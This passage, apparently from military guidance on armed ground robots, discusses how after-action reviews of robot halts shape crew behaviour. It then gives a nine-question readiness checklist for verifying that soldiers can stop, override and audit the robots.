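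How leaders use the logs affects what crews do next time, because after-action reviews, as Longo notes, shape how operators expect to be judged later. If a driver gets into trouble for one unnecessary halt, the whole platoon will hesitate before the next. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the halt made sense given what was on the screen, and they should cover near misses as well as accidents. Longo also warns that logs and formal authorisations can show control only on paper. One way to check is to give an old log to someone who was not there and see whether they can explain why the robot stopped.

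### A readiness checklist

An officer from another unit could assess the platoon in an afternoon by asking the questions below and requesting a record or demonstration to support each answer. If any answer is "no", the platoon isn't ready to use armed robots, though it may be ready to send a supply vehicle along an empty track.

1. If the visitor picks a robot and a moment, can the nearest soldier name who may stop it, and does it stop?
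2. Did crews meet the time budget in at least 95% of unannounced trials, including trials at night with tired operators?
3. Has every robot obeyed every group halt since the last software update, and how many halts was that?
4. When testers cut the link, did each robot do what the order says it will do?
5. Has the platoon tested on ground and in weather like those it expects, against people trying to jam and deceive it?
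6. Has every driver taken over by hand, and has the platoon finished the task without robots, within the drill intervals it set?
7. In rehearsal, did the commander decide by the decision point, and did the order reach the reserve in time?
8. Can the platoon replay its last trial from the logs and identify who sent each command?
9. Has somebody fixed and retested every failure in the record?
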